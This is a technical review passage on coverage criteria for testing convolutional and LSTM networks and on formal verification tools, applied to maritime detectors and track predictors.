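Harel-Canada and colleagues made the best-known case against neuron coverage in 2020. They modified a standard attack to push neurons' outputs apart, then measured how many errors the resulting images revealed, how natural the images were, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. According to the summary in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), raising neuron coverage can produce less natural images and can even be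 associated with worse fault detection. Unnatural images are a practical problem because a failure on an image that no ship's camera could record is weak evidence about the sensor, and somebody has to spend time filtering such images out.

Surprise coverage has done better than neuron-based measures in experiments cited by Guo and colleagues. In some, it rose with the share of adversarial inputs while neuron-based measures did not, and in others it was a better guide to natural errors. But one comparison found that mutation testing, which deliberately changes a network, was more sensitive to errors than either surprise or neuron coverage. A 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues found that some measures correlate with failures, but that the correlation changes with the dataset, the size of the test set and the type of image change.

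In two studies that Guo and colleagues review, retraining on generated images that raised coverage did not reliably make networks more robust, and an ordinary attack that did not use coverage found more errors.

The survey concludes that more structural coverage doesn't necessarily improve error detection, and that researchers should design measures around what they want to test, such as robustness. Guo and colleagues still call coverage-guided testing a "cornerstone" of quality assurance for networks, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence they collected. A high coverage figure should count as almost no evidence that a ship detector is reliable. This also removes one objection to Koch and colleagues' proposal to judge systems only by inputs and outputs, since an auditor loses little by not seeing the neuron counts.

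### Neural Coverage and its 2026 review

Yuan and colleagues accepted much of this criticism and in 2023 proposed a replacement, Neural Coverage (NLC). They set out eight requirements, including that a measure should use the neurons' continuous outputs instead of a threshold, account for how neurons vary together, and have no settings for the tester to choose. NLC met all eight and outperformed older measures in their experiments.

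NLC uses covariance, which is large and positive when two neurons tend to rise and fall together, and large and negative when one rises as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, or spread. For a layer l with m neurons:

NLC(l) = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The total is the sum over all layers. A test set that makes the neurons vary more gets a higher score.

Kim and colleagues object that this isn't a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and updated the score only when it rose, but this makes the final score depend on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 run first, and 100 if they run last.

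The effect is smaller on real networks but still noticeable. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of three networks. The lowest score was up to 4.2% below the highest on a set of small photographs, and up to 10.4% below it on a larger and more varied set. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, so the score depends little on the rest of the network. Because NLC has no maximum, an auditor can't express it as a percentage or use it to tell when testing is complete.

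Kim and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is less decisive. Yuan and colleagues had ranked test sets in advance and checked which measures reproduced the ranking. They assumed, among other things, that ordinary test images reveal faults better than images with small adversarial changes that leave the network's answers intact. Kim and colleagues tried both kinds on 101 deliberately damaged networks. The ordinary images exposed 44 and the altered ones 46, which contradicts the assumed order, but only by two networks. Kim and colleagues also seem to have altered the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues had altered a tenth of it.

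Two of the five reviewers, Kim and Yoo, helped to invent surprise adequacy, a rival measure, but anyone can repeat the arithmetic about the order of tests, and it is enough to rule out NLC as a pass mark. Kim and colleagues still think NLC could help steer a test generator, and they had no complaint about the experiment in which Yuan and colleagues used it that way. They recommend comparing measures in future on real or planted faults, though nobody has yet assembled a good collection of real ones.

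### Using coverage to find gaps in test data

Defenders of coverage can more modestly claim that low coverage may be a sign that something is missing from the test data, even if high coverage proves nothing, and there is some evidence for this. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of handwritten digits in a network of 268 neurons, about 84 of which were active for each image. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for images of different digits. Guo and colleagues report that neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rise as a test set includes more classes, especially when it has few to begin with.

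A tester could use this on the bearing sensor by looking for neurons that are often active on the training images but never on the test images. The training images that activate these neurons most strongly might show ships bow-on against a low sun, in which case the tester would know to photograph similar scenes for the test set. This use needs no pass mark, and flaws in the measure don't matter much, because a person looks at the images before deciding anything.

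The evidence for coverage concerns classes, but the sensor recognises only one, cargo ships, so that evidence may not carry over to differences in distance, angle or light. For these, counting the images in each combination of conditions is simpler and much easier to explain to an auditor. Coverage is most likely to be useful for differences that nobody thought to list, although comparing test data with training data can't reveal anything that both lack.

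Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a development process for aviation that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean worked out. The process includes evaluating the trained network on a separate test dataset and independently checking that the data are complete and representative. A list of inactive neurons could support the check on the data. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* expects structural measures to become part of certification because they resemble those for ordinary software. That resemblance is a weak reason because the measures have predicted faults poorly.

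No known study has applied these measures to a maritime detector. Guo and colleagues mention none in their survey, but they group datasets that appear in only one study under "other", which could include a ship dataset. Most of the research uses small standard image collections, and 64 of the 89 studies include the handwritten digits. The closest common application is driving, where many of the networks output a steering angle instead of boxes around objects.

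The missing experiment would not be difficult, because Liang and colleagues' 100,576 labelled images from Zhoushan are enough to build many equal-sized test sets with different shares of missed ships. Researchers could then check whether any coverage measure rises with the number of misses, and whether it drops when they leave out all images taken in rain.

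## Structural tests for LSTM networks

Neuron coverage is a poor indicator of faults in a convolutional network, and on an LSTM it also fails to account for the order of events. In 2018 and 2019, three groups of researchers proposed measures designed for networks with memory. These measures fit an LSTM's structure much better, but there is little evidence that they find the faults that matter for ship safety.

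### Why neuron coverage misses the order of events

To apply neuron coverage to an LSTM, a tester can "unroll" it by making a copy of the network for each step and treating the copies as successive layers. The track predictor reads 60 reports, so it becomes a network with 60 layers. The tester then checks whether each neuron in each copy exceeds the threshold in at least one test.

Suppose one neuron is active whenever the other ship is turning. One test contains a turn at step 10, and another contains a turn at step 40. The neuron's copies at steps 10 and 40 both count as covered, just as they would if one test contained both turns. But no test contains a ship that turns twice, and the network may handle that case badly.

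Du and colleagues point out that unrolling also works poorly for sequences of varied lengths. A longer sequence adds layers, so coverage has no fixed total to be measured against. Unlike a layer in a convolutional network, an unrolled layer has no consistent role across inputs. Step 10, for example, may fall in the middle of a turn on one track and on a straight stretch of another.

Full neuron coverage is also too easy to reach. *RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) treated each step of each layer as one neuron in a language model with two layers and ten steps. This gave only 20 neurons, and at most four inputs covered them all.

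### testRNN

*testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presented a tool for testing LSTMs. One of the four researchers, James Sharp, worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and the British defence ministry partly funded the work. Huang and colleagues revised the tool's measures in a 2021 journal version.

A hidden state can contain hundreds of numbers, so the tool first condenses it. At each step t, it adds up the positive entries to get P(t) and the negative entries to get N(t). It also averages the forget gate over all the cells. The journal version's experiments used these three measures:

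| Measure | What a test must do to cover a condition |
|---|---|
| Boundary coverage | Push the average forget gate at step t close to its highest training value |
| Step-wise coverage | Cause a large change, \|P(t) − P(t−1)\| + \|N(t) − N(t−1)\|, at step t |
| Temporal coverage | Make \|P(t) + N(t)\| follow a particular pattern over several steps |

For boundary and step-wise coverage, the tool rescales each value so that 0 is the lowest value in the training data and 1 the highest. In the experiments, boundary coverage required a forget gate value of at least 0.8, and step-wise coverage required a change of at least 0.6. For temporal coverage, the tool splits the curve into equal segments and gives each a letter for a low, medium or high average. Five segments and three letters give 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns, and temporal coverage is the share of them that the tests have produced.

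The 2019 tool had similar measures under other names (gate, cell and sequence coverage), but users set the thresholds by hand on the raw values. A more important change concerns the search for tests. The 2019 tool deliberately did not aim its search at the coverage measures, so that nobody could game them. The 2021 version aims at them directly, so a high score from it is weaker evidence of thorough testing. Its genetic search works like this:

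1. The program changes existing tests at random until coverage almost stops rising.
2. It picks a condition that no test has met, and the test that comes closest to meeting it.
3. It makes several random variations of that test.
4. It measures how far each variation is from meeting the condition. For a pattern, this is the total distance by which the segment averages miss their required ranges.
5. It keeps the closest few, including earlier ones, and varies them again until one meets the condition or the program reaches its limit.

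Most genetic searches also combine two parents. Huang and colleagues left this step out because half of one sequence joined to half of another may be meaningless. Joining two AIS tracks this way, for example, would make the ship appear to jump from one position to another.

They tried the tool on four LSTM networks. One read handwritten digits row by row, one classified film reviews as positive or negative, one predicted a chemical property of molecules, and one recognised human actions in video. A test counted as a failure if the network gave a different answer after a change to the input that should not have mattered. The table compares random changes with the genetic search, using the same number of tests for both.

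| Network | Tests | Temporal coverage, random | Temporal coverage, genetic | Failures, random | Failures, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 | 66% | 79% | 226 | 244 |
| Film reviews | 10,000 | 77% | 82% | 308 | 367 |
| Molecules | 2,000 | 91% | 95% | 812 | 834 |
| Video | 10,000 | 31% | 66% | 3,613 | 4,201 |

The genetic search raised coverage on all four networks but found only 3% to 19% more failures. However, it spread the failures more widely. On the digits, they came from 32 starting images instead of 18.

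Temporal coverage did better at showing that a test set lacked variety. When Huang and colleagues generated 5,000 tests from images of a single digit, the tests covered 38% of the patterns. Tests generated from all ten digits covered 79%. Neuron coverage rose only from 93% to 100%, so a tester could hardly have told from it that nine digits were missing.

### A turn worked by hand

The one-cell LSTM from the earlier worked example is small enough to show how temporal coverage applies to a turn. Suppose its input is the change in another ship's course since the previous AIS report, divided by 5°. The reports arrive every ten seconds, and both memory values start at zero. The other ship heads due east, turns 10° to starboard during reports 5 and 6, and then holds its new course.

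With one cell, |P(t) + N(t)| is the absolute value of the hidden state. The limits between the letters are invented here, with "a" below 0.16, "b" between 0.16 and 0.34, and "c" above 0.34.

| Reports | Courses | Size of hidden state | Average | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 090°, 090° | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.04 | a |
| 3 and 4 | 090°, 090° | 0.07, 0.09 | 0.08 | a |
| 5 and 6 | 095°, 100° | 0.49, 0.59 | 0.54 | c |
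| 7 and 8 | 100°, 100° | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.32 | b |
| 9 and 10 | 100°, 100° | 0.29, 0.26 | 0.28 | b |

The turn produces the pattern aacbb. The last two letters are "b" even though the ship is steady again, because the cell's memory of the turn fades slowly. The pattern therefore describes the network's memory as well as the ship's movement.

A ship that never turns gives aaaaa, and one that makes the same turn during reports 1 and 2 gives cbbbb. With the pattern from the first turn, these make three of the 243 possible patterns, so temporal coverage is 1.2%. If a tester counted the cell as covered once its value had exceeded 0.5 at any step, the first turn alone would give 100% coverage, and testing the early turn would not increase it.

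The result depends heavily on the limits. If the tester lowered the upper limit from 0.34 to 0.32, reports 7 and 8 would become "c" and the first turn would count as aaccb. Some of the 243 patterns may also be impossible in any real track, and nobody knows which, so a tester can't say what a good score would be.

### DeepStellar and DeepCruiser

A different approach is to turn the network into a map of states that a tester can count. Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *DeepCruiser*, tried this on an LSTM that converts speech to text, then developed it into DeepStellar the following year. DeepStellar builds the map in four steps:

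1. It runs the training data through the network and records the network's internal state, a list of numbers, after every step.
2. It finds the few directions in which these lists vary most, a method called principal component analysis, and ignores the rest.
3. It divides each direction into equal intervals, which form a grid. All the lists that fall in the same box of the grid count as one abstract state.
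4. It records every move from one box to another and how often it occurs. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them.

Let S be the boxes that the training data reached and D the moves between them, and let S′ and D′ be those that the tests reached. The two basic measures are:

State coverage = |S′ ∩ S| / |S|

Transition coverage = |D′ ∩ D| / |D|

The symbol ∩ means the items in both sets. Another measure counts boxes just outside those the training data reached, which the network might enter during an unfamiliar manoeuvre.

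Suppose the track predictor has one group of boxes for ships on a steady course and another for turning ships. Tests in which ships start to turn but never return to a steady course could reach all the boxes, so state coverage would be complete. Transition coverage would reveal that the move back to steady was missing. However, it measures only pairs of successive steps, so it may not distinguish a one-minute turn from a five-minute turn, since both could use the same moves.

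The size of the grid is arbitrary and greatly affects coverage. In DeepCruiser, the same 100 recordings on the same network covered 26.1% of the states when each of three directions was divided into ten intervals, but only 5.5% when each was divided into 100. The number of states rose from 553 to 263,106.

For DeepStellar, Du and colleagues tried 13 grids on an LSTM that reads handwritten digits and got between 28 and 194,765 states. The finest grid gave 213,978 moves between states, or about 1.1 per state. Most states then have only one move out, so the map is closer to a list of individual training images than to a summary of the network's behaviour. *Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) instead refines the map step by step to measure the robustness of LSTMs and related networks that process text.

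In the main DeepStellar experiment, each method started from 100 digit images and ran for six hours. The results below are averages of five runs on the LSTM. DeepTest is an older tool that uses neuron coverage on the unrolled network.

| Search method | State coverage | Transition coverage | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by state coverage | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| Guided by transition coverage | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
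| Random | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |
| DeepTest | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 |

A search guided by state coverage found about 39 times as many failures as random testing. On a GRU network, it found 3.5 times as many. All the failures came from variations of the same 100 images, so many probably repeat the same mistake.

The transition figures are a reason not to use coverage as a pass mark. The search with the highest transition coverage found fewer than half as many failures as the state-guided search. Random testing also had higher transition coverage than the state-guided search, but found very few failures.

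Huang and colleagues later compared DeepStellar and testRNN on a digit-recognition LSTM, with 100,000 tests each. DeepStellar found 1,588 failures when guided by states and 1,661 when guided by transitions, while testRNN found 1,830. But testRNN found 1,778 with random changes alone, so most of its lead came from how it altered the images rather than from its coverage measures.

The same map could be used in a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks a network in service. Du and colleagues compared the states that a new input produced with those of normal examples that had the same answer. This detected deliberately altered inputs with scores of up to 97 for digits and 89 for speech, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but the speech score fell to 50 with some of the finest grids.

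### RNN-Test

RNN-Test searches for inputs that put the network's memory into an unusual combination. In an LSTM, the new hidden state h(t) normally tends to rise with the previous hidden state h(t−1) and the new cell state c(t). The program picks a step and changes the input to increase this sum over the network's layers:

Σ [h(t−1) + c(t) − h(t)]

This pushes the first two values up and the third down, against their usual relationship. The program calculates which change to the input increases the sum fastest. It can also add the goal of reaching parts of the memory that no test has covered.

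Guo, Zhao and colleagues measure the coverage of LSTM states in two ways. Hidden state coverage counts an entry of the hidden state vector as covered once it has been the largest entry at some step. Each step can cover only one entry, so full coverage of a layer with 256 cells needs at least 256 steps. Cell state coverage divides the range of tanh(c), where c is the cell state, into five sections and counts the entries that reach each one. Neither measure depends on the previous step, so both can miss untested orderings of states, as neuron coverage can.

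The main trials of RNN-Test used a language model, a spelling corrector and a speech recogniser. The baselines were random changes, a standard attack called FGSM, and DLFuzz, which combines an attack with neuron coverage. On 20 speech recordings, RNN-Test made the transcript worse every time, compared with 90% for FGSM, 67.5% for DLFuzz and 41% for random changes. On the spelling corrector, its best success rate was 76.4%, against 73.6% for both FGSM and DLFuzz.

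When the researchers removed the first goal and searched only for higher coverage, the success rate on speech fell to 40% with hidden state coverage, which is no better than random changes, and to 55% with cell state coverage. The inconsistency search probably accounts for most of the tool's success.

RNN-Test's largest reported advantage is over testRNN on an LSTM that classifies digits. It produced failures from 348 of 500 images (69.6%) with hidden state coverage and 279 (55.8%) with cell state coverage, while testRNN's best result was 63 failures in 2,000 tests (3.15%). However, Guo, Zhao and colleagues took testRNN's results from its paper and ran RNN-Test on a different network, which had one LSTM layer and 96.9% accuracy, compared with two layers and 98.7% for testRNN's. RNN-Test also calculates the change most likely to cause a failure, whereas testRNN adds random noise. The comparison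 shows that a directed attack makes a digit classifier fail more often than noise does, but it can't establish which coverage measure is better.

The researchers also checked whether higher coverage correlated with worse performance by the three main networks. They found weak positive or even negative correlations, and they advise against judging a test method by its coverage score.

### Work since 2019

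Measures for recurrent networks have received little attention since. The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues, which searched for studies up to April of that year, lists only three sources of measures specific to recurrent networks: DeepStellar, testRNN and RNN-Test. It also describes measures for transformers and reinforcement learning agents. One measure proposed for such agents in 2024 counts the combinations of situation and action that the tests have exercised, and it might suit software that steers a ship.

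Recent work has mostly moved to large language models. *RACC* (2026) reports that most older coverage measures need too much computation at that scale and that only five neuron-level measures can be adapted. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) lists an LSTM among the networks on which researchers tried NLC, a general measure based on how neurons vary together that was not designed for an LSTM's memory. Ship track predictors are also moving to transformers, which have no gates or cell state, so testRNN's gate measure would not apply to them.

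### Sequences no ship could sail

An image of a digit stays readable with a little added noise, but a small change to an AIS sequence can make it physically impossible. For example, adding 0.001° to the latitude in one report makes the ship appear 111 metres further north. To return within ten seconds, it would need a sideways speed of about 22 knots, but its reported speed and course stay the same.

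Such a sequence is still a fair test of how the predictor handles a faulty position report, but not of how it handles manoeuvres, and a coverage score would mix the two. Huang and colleagues faced a similar problem with molecules, where a random change to the text description could make it invalid. They solved it by rewriting the description in an equivalent form. For ships, a tester could change the rudder angle or the start of a turn in a motion simulator, then recalculate every position, speed and course.

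The tester also needs a definition of failure. A digit classifier fails when a small change to its input changes its answer from 3 to 8, but a track predictor's output shifts slightly with almost any change to its input. Someone has to decide how many metres of error are acceptable, and that limit should depend on how closely the ships will pass.

### Evidence for use at sea

None of the three projects tested a network on vehicle tracks or machinery data. All three used the digit LSTM, which always receives 28 rows in the same order with none missing, and each input has only one right answer. The speech recognisers are closer to the network that monitors a propeller bearing, since both process a long, noisy signal. DeepCruiser's changes to recordings, such as added noise, different volume and filtered frequencies, could be adapted to vibration data. No benchmark is similarly close to the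 track predictor.

The experiments also counted failures on inputs that a program had altered, rather than in normal use. Huang and colleagues distinguish testing that looks for defects, in which they include coverage-guided testing, from testing that represents typical use. They write that only testing that represents typical use can give confidence in a system's reliability. A classification society therefore has no good reason to accept a temporal coverage figure as evidence of how often a track predictor will fail.

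As with neuron coverage, developers could still use these measures to look for gaps in the test data. If many of the patterns that occur only in the training tracks come from ships that turn twice within ten minutes, the test set needs more such ships. Developers should choose the letters or the grid before seeing any results. In DeepStellar's experiments, the same 100 digit images covered 86% of the states on one grid and 55% on another.

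## Mathematical proof of a network's behaviour

Tests show only how a network handles the inputs tried. Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a stated set. The user gives a verification tool the network, the set of inputs and a condition on the output. The tool proves that the condition holds for every input in the set, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

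The most common condition is local robustness. For a classifier that gives the picture x₀ the label c, it is:

for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i: f_c(x) > f_k(x) for every other label k

Here xᵢ is one number in the input, f_k(x) is the score for label k, and ε is the largest change allowed. If ε is two brightness steps out of 255, each of the 1,228,800 numbers in the bearing sensor's resized frame can take up to five values. A single proof then covers all the possible pictures, and their number has about 859,000 digits.

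### Bounding a small network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and this output:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates lower and upper bounds on the value at each step. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, so the network meets the requirement, but an upper bound of 2 doesn't prove it. The bound is too high because the method calculates each neuron's range separately, without accounting for the fact that the two neurons share the same inputs and can never both be on.

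Splitting the problem into cases recovers the true value. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron is off and the first gives at most 1. If x₂ > x₁, the first neuron is off and the second gives at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1.

Linear bounds can give the same answer without splitting. If the input v of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then:

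ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (v + 1)/2. Adding the bounds for the two neurons gives (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2, which equals 1 because the inputs cancel. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that such bounds are exact for weighted sums and lose precision only at nonlinear functions.

The bounds are not always this tight. Any line αv with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for ReLU, and a common choice is α = u/(u − l). If x₂ can only reach 0.5, that choice gives slopes of 2/3 and 1/3 for the two neurons, and a lower bound of (x₁ − x₂)/3 for the output. This can be as low as −0.17, although the output is never negative. Making the two slopes equal raises the bound to 0. A method called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes throughout a network to tighten its bounds.

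A star set describes a shape by a centre, some directions, and linear limits on how far the shape extends in those directions. In the example, the possible inputs form a square. An exact method cuts the square along the line x₁ = x₂ and follows the two triangles separately, while a faster method keeps one shape that is slightly too large.

### Exact methods and case splitting

Exact methods search all the cases. A constraint solver looks for an input that satisfies the network's equations and also breaks the requirement. If no such input exists, the requirement holds. Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU an extra variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For an input v between l and u, the neuron's output y must satisfy:

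y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ v − l(1 − a)

If a is 1, y must equal v, and if a is 0, y must be 0. A standard optimisation program can then search for the highest output.

Proving a network's behaviour is difficult because the number of cases can double with every neuron. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of object detection in sonar images, notes that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

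Modern tools combine bounds with case splitting, a method called branch and bound:

1. The tool usually searches for a counterexample first, because finding one settles the question quickly.
2. If it finds none, it calculates bounds for the whole input set.
3. If the bounds are too loose, it picks a neuron that could be on or off and treats the two possibilities as separate cases. It can also split the range of an input.
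4. It calculates new bounds for each case, drops the cases it has proved, and splits the rest again.

A leading tool, α,β-CROWN, works this way. MathWorks, which offers an interface to it, notes that the method is complete for networks whose only nonlinear functions are made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, meaning it always finds the answer with enough time. That guarantee doesn't extend to LSTMs or to detectors that use smooth functions.

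### The 2026 competition

The best current measure of these tools is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July 2026 results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The table shows some of its results. The time limits are per problem, and some are averages.

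| Network | Weights | Input numbers | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 348 s | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small YOLO detector | not given | 8,112 | 300 s | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
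| Networks trained for provable robustness | not given | 3,072 or more | 360 s | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu networks, some runs took days and others never finished. Three tools have now solved all 186 problems, each within two minutes.

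The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Several benchmarks also exclude easy problems, so the share of problems solved doesn't show how often a tool would succeed on ordinary images.

Tests of six networks trained for provable robustness give a better indication. Each network was tested on 10,000 images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. When each pixel could change by two brightness steps, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for changes of eight steps classified 57.2% correctly, and robustness was proved for 35.5%. Developers may therefore have to accept a less accurate detector to get proofs that cover larger changes.

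The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, and its developers had an AI system write its code in two months. Many tools also analyse a network as if its arithmetic were exact, while a ship's computer rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that another program can check, which would also help a classification society that doesn't trust the original tool.

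### Convolutional networks and detectors

A convolution is a weighted sum, so linear bounds handle it exactly. The problem is the number of neurons that follow it. Even if only one in a thousand of the 13.1 million outputs in the ship detector's first layer could be either on or off, there would be about 13,000 neurons to split into on and off cases. Max pooling adds more cases, because any of the four numbers in a block might be the largest.

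The YOLO detector in the competition is much smaller than a practical one. Its input is 52 by 52 pixels, so the cargo ship five miles away would be a third of a pixel long. The property is also weak, because at least one box must still predict the same object with a high enough score, but that box doesn't have to be in the right place. The proof covers only the network's raw output, before the program removes overlapping boxes.

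*VerifIoU* (2024) calculates bounds on the overlap between the box that a runway detector predicts and the true box. Suppose the true box is 10 pixels wide, and the network's bounds place the left and right edges of the predicted box within one pixel of the true edges, with the top and bottom edges matching exactly. Bounding each step of the overlap formula separately gives a minimum of 0.57, because it combines the smallest shared area with the largest predicted box, and these can't occur together. The true minimum is 0.8, when both edges move inwards. *VerifIoU* also bounds the formula as a whole, which avoids this error. The paper leaves YOLO and the removal of overlapping boxes to future work.

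### LSTM networks

To handle the products in an LSTM, a tool has to bound a curved surface instead of a single curve. For σ(x) × tanh(y), it looks for two flat planes that enclose the surface over the possible range of x and y:

A₁x + B₁y + C₁ ≤ σ(x) × tanh(y) ≤ A₂x + B₂y + C₂

An earlier tool, Prover, fits each plane separately to sampled points, then shifts any plane that cuts through the surface. DeepPrism, from *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, fits both planes together to keep the space between them small.

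Any looseness left in the bounds carries over into the next step. In the one-cell LSTM from the earlier example, suppose the old cell state lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and the forget gate between 0.85 and 0.95. Their product lies between 0.595 and 0.855. If the input gate lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and the candidate value between −0.5 and −0.4, the new cell state lies between 0.27 and 0.635. The width of the range has grown from 0.2 to 0.365 in one step, and linear bounds slow this growth but don't stop it.

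The table gives the percentage of handwritten digits for which each tool proved that changing each input value by up to 0.012 would not change an LSTM's answer.

| Steps | Cells per layer | Layers | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14 | 53 |

More cells made the proofs easier in these tests, but more layers and more steps made them harder. The track predictor has 60 steps, so these results give little reason to expect useful bounds for it. Dividing the range of x and y into smaller rectangles can help. For a two-layer network and a larger change of 0.020, using 16 rectangles instead of two raised DeepPrism's share from as little as 7% to 64%, but roughly doubled the running time.

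*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) splits individual neurons instead. The method favours neurons that strongly influence the answer and starts with the earliest time steps, where a split can tighten the bounds at all later ones. In the paper's worked example, the correct label's score is at least 0.18, but another label's could be as high as 0.21, so the proof fails. After one split, the correct label's lower bound is above the other label's upper bound in both cases (0.23 against 0.19, and 0.27 against 0.17). The experiments used recurrent networks without gates, which are simpler than LSTMs.

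Several tools accept recurrent networks, but none of the competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses one. One of the solved benchmarks, which is relevant to machinery monitoring, uses convolutional networks to estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings over time. The properties to be proved include that the estimate stays within an expected range. A supplier that wants proofs for a bearing monitor might therefore do better with a convolutional network than with an LSTM.

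The track predictor outputs a position instead of a label, so it needs a different property. One option is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. With a constant of 3, an input error of 10 metres could move the predicted position by at most 30 metres. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) develops this approach for recurrent networks. As with input-to-state stability, a predictor could meet this limit and still predict the wrong position.

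### Proofs about ships

Proofs about neural networks used on ships are hard to find. *ROSAR* defines two robustness properties for a YOLOX detector that finds objects in sonar images, but calls formal proof infeasible in most cases for detectors of that size. Adversarial attacks can find violations instead, but failing to find any doesn't prove that the detector has these properties.

The closest result for collision avoidance is *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024). A network learns to steer a simulated ship, but it can choose only manoeuvres that separate software has checked against a formal version of some of the COLREGs. These manoeuvres are guaranteed to comply with the formal rules if the software's assumptions about the other ship hold. The proof doesn't cover the network's weights or the cameras.

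*Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes a docking system that researchers tried on a model ship. The system's safety guarantees concern a symbolic controller, not a neural network.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports a proof that a neural network always docks a spacecraft without crashing from any starting point in a bounded region. The spacecraft moves in only two dimensions, and the paper says the result also shows that current methods are limited to small inputs and fairly simple motion. Docking a ship would add wind, current and a much more complicated response to the engines.

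### From pixel changes to fog

A proof about small pixel changes doesn't cover fog or spray on the lens. It doesn't even cover the next clear picture, because a slight roll of the ship changes many pixels by more than two brightness steps. The tool can't check each new frame in service, since a proof may take minutes and the bearing sensor's camera delivers 15 frames a second.

Allowing larger changes doesn't solve this. If the haze in the earlier example is as bright as the sky (200), the hull's brightness rises from 50 to 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170. To include this picture, ε would have to be at least 120. The set would then also include a plain grey picture in which every pixel is 125. That picture contains no ship, but the detector would have to report one to pass.

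A better input set contains only the changes that fog can cause. For the simple fog above, it is:

x(t) = t·x₀ + (1 − t)·200, for t from 0.2 to 1

The only unknown is now t, the share of light that gets through. This formula is a weighted sum, so a developer could add it to the network as a new first layer. An existing tool could then try either to prove that the sensor finds the ship at every fog density in the range, or to find a density at which it doesn't. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a realistic version would also need the distance to each part of the scene.

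Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, did something similar for an infrared system that detects wildfires from the air. Its classifier has 92,481 weights and receives two images of 25 by 25 pixels. They added a layer that makes a fire up to twice as bright, then checked whether the network's confidence could fall below its original value. α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 cases within five minutes each, proving that confidence could not fall in 1,134 and finding counterexamples in the other 877. A fall in confidence doesn't necessarily mean a missed fire, but a test at a few brightness levels could easily overlook such a fall.

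They also tested blur, with two unknowns for the fire's position, one for the amount of blur and one for its brightness. The network had to keep detecting the fire across the full range of these values. The tool proved this for 548 cases, found counterexamples for 212, and reached the four-hour limit on each of the other 1,251. Because the tool couldn't handle the sensor manufacturer's blur formula, a second network approximated it. The proofs therefore depend on the accuracy of that approximation, which Refaeli and colleagues checked by testing.

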